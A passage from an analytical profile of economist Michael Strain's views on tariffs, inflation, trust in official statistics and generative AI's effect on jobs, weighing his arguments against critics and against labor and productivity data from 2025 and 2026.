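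Defenders of tariffs think economists measure the wrong things. Oren Cass, the founder of the conservative group American Compass, argues that making goods at home has a value that prices do not capture, because it supports innovation, secure supplies and the places where factories operate. On this view, a tariff is meant to raise import prices so that companies invest in American production. That investment takes years, so studies of a two-year trade war cannot rule it out. But companies need to believe a tariff will last before they build a plant, and Trump has changed his tariffs repeatedly.

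Strain accepts that there is a legitimate debate about tariffs on goods that matter for defense or economic resilience and come through rival countries such as China. But he thinks these goods are a small fraction of what Trump has taxed, and he would remove most of the remaining tariffs.

### Interest rates and a forecast that went wrong

Strain thought that removing tariffs would not be enough to bring inflation back to 2 percent because demand was also too strong. In September 2025, he argued that the federal funds rate, the overnight rate through which the Fed influences other borrowing costs, did not seem to be holding back consumers or businesses much at 4.4 percent. The Fed still cut the rate three times before the end of the year.

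He also worried about Trump's pressure on the Fed. If businesses expect the Fed to keep interest rates low for a president's short-term political benefit, they will raise prices now in anticipation of inflation. Strain wrote that this might push up prices even more in 2026 than it had in 2025, so leaving the Fed alone was in Trump's own interest.

Inflation did get worse, reaching 4.2 percent in June 2026 according to The Spectator's *Trump has betrayed voters on inflation* (2026). This only weakly supports Strain's position on interest rates, because a war had broken out in the meantime. In August, Wingrove, Niquette and Lucey (2026) reported in *Trump's 'Golden Age' economy pitch fizzles with midterm voters* that gasoline had passed $4 a gallon amid the fallout from the conflict with Iran.

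One of Strain's own forecasts also went wrong because of the war. In December 2025, he wrote in Project Syndicate that Trump's deregulatory and energy policies would raise productivity and put "downward pressure on many of the prices households face." Eight months later, households faced upward pressure on prices instead. He could reasonably answer that he was describing the effect of domestic policy over several years and that a wartime oil shock is not a fair test of it. Still, he had presented energy as a point in Trump's favor on the cost of living, and it became one of the main reasons voters were unhappy. By September 2026, he was asking in the title of a column how high interest rates would need to go under Kevin Warsh, the new Fed chairman.

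### The value of official statistics

All of these arguments rely on government data, which became a political issue in 2025. On August 1, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of employment for May and June by 258,000. Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He claimed that she had faked the jobs numbers before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the latest figures were "rigged" to make Republicans look bad.

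Strain and three co-authors, including Bloom and Groshen, point out in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (2026) that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. The Bureau revises its figures every month as more employers answer its survey, and the average revision had been about 79,000. The one in August 2025 was unusually large but ranked only 28th of the 482 they examined, going back to 1985. Trump also cited an earlier correction of 818,000 jobs, but the Bureau had announced it in August 2024, more than two months before the election, when it was more likely to hurt Harris than help her. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, defended the firing by saying that the president's own people would make the numbers more reliable.

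Strain worked with confidential government records at the Census Bureau and co-wrote a 2017 paper on why government data matter. The new paper is an attempt to put a dollar value on public trust in those data.

The analysis starts from an index of economic policy uncertainty, which measures the share of newspaper articles that use terms related to the subject. The index averaged 251 in the week before the firing and 378 in the week after. Some of that rise came from other news. Bloom and colleagues used the usual relationship between revisions and the index to attribute about 8 points of the 127-point rise to the jobs revision. Adriana Kugler also announced her resignation from the Federal Reserve Board on the afternoon of the firing, and trade policy was in the news.

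To isolate the effect of the firing, they searched Google News. Of 253 articles that week mentioning "uncertainty," 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so their preferred estimate attributes 18.6 percent of the remaining rise to the firing. For their upper bound, they considered only McEntarfer and Kugler and divided the rise according to how many articles named each. They then took earlier research finding that a 90-point rise lasting a month reduced industrial production by 1.1 percent and employment by 0.35 percent, and scaled those effects down to a single week.

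| Estimated effect of the firing | Preferred estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the remaining rise | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Rise in the uncertainty index | 22 points | 83 points |
| Lost output | $19.3 billion | $73.2 billion |
| Lost jobs | 31,000 | 119,000 |

The Bureau's budget was $704 million, so the preferred estimate comes to about $27 of lost output for every dollar of budget. Bloom and colleagues round this to $25. They consider it conservative, because the public did not lose all trust in the data and because the data have many uses besides reducing uncertainty.

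The estimate may also be too high. The index counts articles, so a widely reported firing can raise it even if no company changes its plans. The authors answer that the index often falls once press coverage fades, even when people remain uncertain. They also apply a percentage drop in industrial production to a full year's GDP, although services are usually steadier than factories. If the effect faded within a few months, the loss would be much smaller.

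The $25 figure compares the damage from one political act with the agency's entire budget, so it does not imply that another dollar for the Bureau would produce $25. The authors call the calculation "back-of-the-envelope," which seems right to me, but it reasonably supports the claim that distrust in official data could easily cost more than the data do. Two of the people involved had a personal connection to the dispute. Erica Groshen ran the Bureau from 2013 to 2017, and McEntarfer commented on the draft.

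### The columns of autumn 2026

Strain made the argument for general readers in September, in AEI's *Lies, Election Lies, and Trump’s Statisticians*. The summary accuses Trump of "recklessly undermining trust" in an agency that should be apolitical and of endangering a pillar of American prosperity.

In October 2026, he argued in AEI's *Trump Has Failed to Listen to Voters on Inflation* that voters regard rapid inflation as a policy failure and that neither party has properly learned this. He had given Trump the same warning ten months earlier, telling him to stop repeating Biden's mistake of arguing with Americans about their own experience. He wrote then that Biden might still be president if he had handled the politics of inflation better.

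In the week of the November 3 midterm elections, Strain wrote about what the Republican Party should learn for its future after Trump in AEI's *Trump's Economic Agenda Wasn't Republican Enough*. He found that Trump had failed to deliver the increases he promised in manufacturing jobs and in employment rates for native-born Americans. The title fits Strain's views from the previous December, when he praised the corporate tax cuts and deregulation, which he expected to raise investment and wages, and condemned the tariffs and the pressure on the Fed.

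He also still made his older argument. On October 8, between the columns on statistics and inflation, he appeared on two Fox programs to discuss wage growth and the American Dream.

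## Generative AI and jobs, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made generative AI, which produces text, images or code, familiar to the public. It also revived the fear of technological unemployment, the lasting joblessness that results when machines replace people who want to work. Since 2023 Strain has argued that AI will change what many people do at work but will not leave large numbers of people unable to find jobs. He relies heavily on the history in his 2020 book, which describes how computers and robots eliminated many middle-wage jobs while other kinds of jobs grew.

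### Extinction and democracy

*The Inflated Sum of AI Fears*, published in Diplomatic Courier in June 2023, was Strain's response to a poll in which nearly half of people were concerned that AI might end the human race. He called this view "astonishingly pessimistic." In 1800, 43 percent of children died before age five. By 2017 the figure was 4 percent, largely because of technology and the wealth it created. He thought AI was more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, by developing drugs that stop a pandemic or helping scientists detect an asteroid.

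The mortality figures are good evidence that technology has improved human life, but they provide little evidence about the risk of extinction. In the open letter that Strain quoted, technology leaders asked whether people might lose control of civilization to nonhuman minds. Vaccines and electric motors have no plans of their own, so their record cannot show whether people would keep control of systems that do. Strain did not answer this point in the column or in his statement to the Senate that November. AI could also reduce one danger while adding another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that someone could use a system with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

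Strain was equally relaxed about AI's effect on democracy. He accepted that deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) of politicians were a real threat, but he expected companies to profit from building tools to detect them. He also hoped that AI tutors would produce better-educated citizens. He did not discuss surveillance, which worried other Project Syndicate contributors more. Project Syndicate's *The AI Apocalypse* sets his view beside that of Daron Acemoglu and two co-authors, who wanted democracies to shut out AI products that lack safeguards against surveillance.

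### Why he expects new jobs

The fullest version of the jobs argument is in Strain (2023), in *AI Insights Forum*, his statement for a Senate forum on November 1. It has five links:

1. New technology lets workers produce more in each hour.
2. Those workers are worth more to firms, which compete harder to hire them.
3. The competition raises wages and incomes.
4. People with higher incomes buy more, including new products that the technology made possible.
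5. Businesses need more workers to meet the demand.

The first link fails for anyone whose whole job a machine can do. A translator who loses work to a program has not become more productive. Strain accepts that this will happen to some people, but he claims that in the economy as a whole, customers who save money on translation will spend it on something else, and someone will have a job supplying that. The last link therefore matters most. Extra spending creates jobs only if people can still produce at least some of what customers want better or more cheaply than machines can. People have been able to do so after every new technology so far, because each technology could do only a limited range of tasks.

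Strain's main evidence is that unemployment has shown no upward trend over five decades that brought the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and factory robots. He added the example of manufacturing in "The Case for AI Optimism," his 2024 essay for National Affairs. According to excerpts in Free Market Alternative's *Americans have largely benefited from the past five decades of breathtaking advances* (2024), manufacturing fell from around a third of all jobs after the Second World War to a fifth in 1980 and less than a tenth today. He attributes most of that decline to technology, and most people still found other work.

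The unemployment rate makes the record look somewhat better than it was, because it leaves out people who neither work nor look for work. The share of men aged 25 to 54 in that group has roughly doubled since the early 1970s. Economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to technology. In 2020, Henry Olsen accused Strain of overlooking these men.

His other main evidence is a finding by David Autor and three co-authors that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Strain likes to ask how anyone could have explained Bruce Springsteen's job to David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist. In June 2023 he described the new kinds of work as "occupations" introduced after 1940. That November he called them "job specialties," which is closer to what Autor's team measured. The team counted new job titles, many of which are specialties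 within old occupations. One of Strain's examples, circuit layout designer, counts as new work even though engineering existed before 1940.

The finding shows that people are bad at imagining future jobs, which Strain thinks is why the fear of mass unemployment keeps returning. But the new work appeared over 78 years, so the finding is less reassuring about how quickly new jobs will appear. Autor's team also found that since 1980 new work has appeared mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A clerk who loses a job may not qualify for those professions and would probably earn less in a service job.

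Strain was most confident in his 2023 Project Syndicate article *The Jobless AI Future Is Still a Long Way Off*, which replied to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would eventually make all jobs unnecessary. He called the odds of a "jobs apocalypse" over at least the next several decades "vanishingly small." He was more worried about a shortage of workers, since the Congressional Budget Office expected the population to grow by only 0.3 percent a year over three decades, about a third of the earlier pace.

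Strain conceded that Musk might be right about the distant future. In that future, abundance might make inequality as we know it meaningless, or a few owners of the machines might collect nearly all the income. He also wondered whether people who did not need to earn a living would try to better themselves or sink into boredom.

The basis for "vanishingly small" is unclear. Twelve days earlier, Strain had told the Senate forum that the disruption was hard to predict because nobody knew how the technology would develop. That uncertainty should also apply to when AI could replace most workers.

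### The bank-teller example

Automated teller machines took over much of bank tellers' work, yet for decades banks did not employ fewer tellers. In *Generative AI's Disruption*, a September podcast interview (Strain, 2024), the host Michael Klein cited Strain's National Affairs essay and said that there were more tellers now than before the machines arrived. Strain agreed and explained that banks had moved tellers to work the machines did badly, such as customer service and difficult problems.

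The example was out of date by then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects another 13 percent decline by 2035. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent, which implies that banks employed over 470,000 tellers in 2010. Teller job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds.

Mobile banking was a major reason. The cash machine automated one task, but the phone automated most of the trip to the bank (commentary in Fortune, 2026). In 2025, 9 percent of customers called branches their main way of banking, down from 36 percent in 2007. Banks hired more loan officers and fraud specialists as retail banking expanded, so Strain's broader claim about new work may still hold. But the history of tellers now suggests that an occupation can adapt to one technology and then shrink because of the next.

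Strain applied the same reasoning to lawyers, who could spend more time on strategy, preparing witnesses and speaking in court if AI drafted their research briefs. Earlier computers had reduced middle-wage employment, and he called it "an open and important question" whether generative AI would have similar effects on the distribution of jobs.

### Policy advice and the National Academies report

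Strain summarized his policy views in a short companion to the 2024 essay, National Review's *Don't Slow the Clock*. He wanted the government to let AI develop, encourage people to work, and keep a strong safety net for those who truly need it. He rejected a pause in AI development as unrealistic, and he rejected a basic income large enough to live on because he thought it would discourage work. He also opposed slowing the adoption of AI by raising taxes on capital or giving workers more bargaining power.

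In the EconoFact interview, he said the government should "get out of the way" of the technology, as the Clinton administration had done with the internet, though in June 2023 he had written that AI should be "appropriately regulated," without giving details. He does not oppose all government involvement. In *Todd Young's AI Playbook* (Strain 2025), he praised the Indiana Republican senator's AI proposals and highlighted a call for Congress to fully fund scientific research it had already authorized.

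These principles are much less specific than his 2014 jobs agenda, which included relocation subsidies and wage supplements that could also help people who lose their jobs to AI.

Strain also served on the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). Its findings, released in November 2024, were more guarded than his columns. Social Science Space's *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (2024) quotes the committee's conclusions that nobody can predict exactly how AI will affect the economy, and that AI could complement human expertise and create valuable new work. The committee's most practical conclusion, as reported in Blatt's *U.S. Should Build Capacity to Rapidly Detect and Respond to AI Developments* (2024), was that the country needs to track AI's progress, adoption and effects on workers in nearly real time. Erik Brynjolfsson,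 the Stanford economist who co-chaired the committee, told an audience that "there's no economic law" guaranteeing benefits for everyone, according to TechTarget's *Researchers AI could polarize jobs reshape future of work*.

The committee also wrote that policymakers, companies and workers can design AI to fit society's values. This is in tension with Strain's National Review piece, where he said the world would be much worse off if past governments had tried to "hold back or shape" new technologies. He wanted policymakers to treat most technological change as a given and adapt to it.

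### How much growth to want

In March 2026 Strain turned to productivity growth in *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (Project Syndicate). He noted that American living standards would double in 24 years if productivity grew at about 3 percent a year, as it did at the peak of the 1990s digital boom, but would take 47 years at about 1.5 percent, the rate after the 2008 financial crisis. He hoped that AI would push growth above 3 percent, and wrote that the benefits of 5 or 6 percent growth would "clearly outweigh the costs."

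The time needed to double is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate. Extending his arithmetic to the faster rates gives:

| Productivity growth per year | Years to double | Level after 24 years (today = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 46.6 | 143 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 203 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 323 |
| 6% | 11.9 | 405 |

The gains are enormous if growth lasts and reaches ordinary households. Strain knows growth may not reach them quickly. He notes in the same column that average British wages stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the eighteenth century, and that some economists think typical workers waited several more decades for better living standards. He also says that faster change makes it harder for laid-off workers to find new jobs.

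Strain would accept 5 or 6 percent because rich countries now have safety nets and much better access to education. He credits these with helping the United States manage the computer age "relatively well," a judgment he admits is controversial. He also asks readers to consider future generations. Many people in the Rust Belt might have preferred slower growth in recent decades, but everyone alive today benefits because earlier generations did not stop electrification.

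The safety net surely helps, but it has never been tested by years of 5 or 6 percent productivity growth. In 2024, Strain wrote that nobody looks back on the policies of the digital era as "a stunning success." He gives no estimate of how many people would lose their jobs at those growth rates or what it would cost to support them.

Growth that fast may also be unlikely. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that AI will not even match the 3 percent productivity growth of the computer age. Charles Jones, the growth economist who warned about misuse, explains why the largest gains may take a long time. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, and slow human steps like this hold back the whole process. In his view, growth accelerates only once machines can do the vast majority of these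 steps. This is a problem for Strain, because the growth he hopes for may require AI to do most of the tasks that his jobs argument leaves to people.

### Critics of the jobs argument

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) uses "the alarmed" for people who expect demand for labor to collapse across much of the economy within a few years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known source of such forecasts. The columnist Jason Riley recounts Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could replace up to half of entry-level white-collar workers and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within five years. The reasoning is that AI substitutes for human intellect in general, so it may also be able to do a laid-off analyst's next job.

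In a 2022 paper, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Megan Juelfs studied what would follow if machines became good substitutes for nearly all labor. The National Academies committee cites the paper in its chapter on the workforce. If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, for example, a person can still get that job by accepting $2, so the damage might show up in wages rather than in the unemployment rate. Korinek and Juelfs conclude that people would then need income from owning capital or from public benefits, which is close to what Strain rejects.

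Korinek and Juelfs do not show that machines will reach this point, and Strain concedes that they might. They disagree mostly about timing. Strain's advice to encourage work makes sense for now if that point is several decades away, but it would leave many people without an adequate income if it is five years away.

Strain has more recently argued that AI will not take all our jobs if people deeply want to contribute to the world and business leaders can make productive use of their talents. His AEI colleague James Pethokoukis quoted him in *The End of Work?* (Faster, Please!, 2026). Few would dispute the first condition, but Amodei and Korinek doubt the second, so Strain restates the disagreement without resolving it.

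Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute criticize Strain's position on different grounds. Like Strain, they think the panic over AI is misplaced, but they blame unemployment and inequality on employers having too much power. At a May event, they recommended better social insurance, easier union organizing and sustained low unemployment (Economic Policy Institute, 2026). Their objection applies to the second and third steps in Strain's argument, where competition among firms passes productivity gains on to workers, because workers with few other job offers may not receive those gains. Strain agrees about the value of low unemployment, but he has opposed strengthening unions since 2014.

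### Jobs and productivity in 2026

So far, employment data mostly support Strain. Unemployment was 4.3 percent in May 2026, according to official figures cited in McGraw Hill's *AI, Automation, and the Future of Work in Banking* (2026). Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Lichtenberg reported in July that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant impact from AI on the American labor market (*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026). Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

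A study by Johnston and Makridis supports Strain's argument more directly. It compares the same industries across states, some of which depend more than others on work that AI can do. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher. Strain predicts this pattern, but places with many programmers may have been growing faster for other reasons.

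Signs are worse in some occupations. The Daily Herald reported official data on 18 occupations exposed to AI. Excluding medical secretaries, who benefited from a health care boom, employment in these occupations fell 1.6 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. The country lost about 130,000 customer service jobs, or 4.8 percent.

Young workers may be doing worse too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI but little change among older workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market* compares this finding with other studies, including one that found job postings in exposed occupations had started to fall in 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to be the cause. Even if AI is responsible, losses of this size are more consistent with the disruption Strain expects than with mass unemployment.

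The growth Strain hopes for has not arrived. In February, Brynjolfsson argued that the productivity take-off was finally visible because the economy had grown well in 2025 while adding only 181,000 jobs (Fortune, 2026). Luck is more skeptical in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Output per hour rose about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but a broader measure of efficiency, adjusted for how hard firms were using their existing workers and equipment, rose only 0.07 percent. In November, Pethokoukis described a Fed paper that found AI was playing little if any part in the upturn (*What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, 2026).

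These numbers come from an economy in which people and businesses are still learning to use AI, and the technology has changed a great deal since Strain began writing about it. In 2024 he told EconoFact that he had asked ChatGPT for five of his articles and received five plausible but fictitious titles. He called accuracy "a major obstacle." AI agents can now carry out long assignments, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision.

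Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said in October 2026 that if he ran the council now, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems over 20 staff members who had or were working toward doctorates. Most of the reaction was negative, including from friends and former colleagues. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman defended his view as uncertain but not obviously wrong, and asked what would happen to the people who learn by doing that work.
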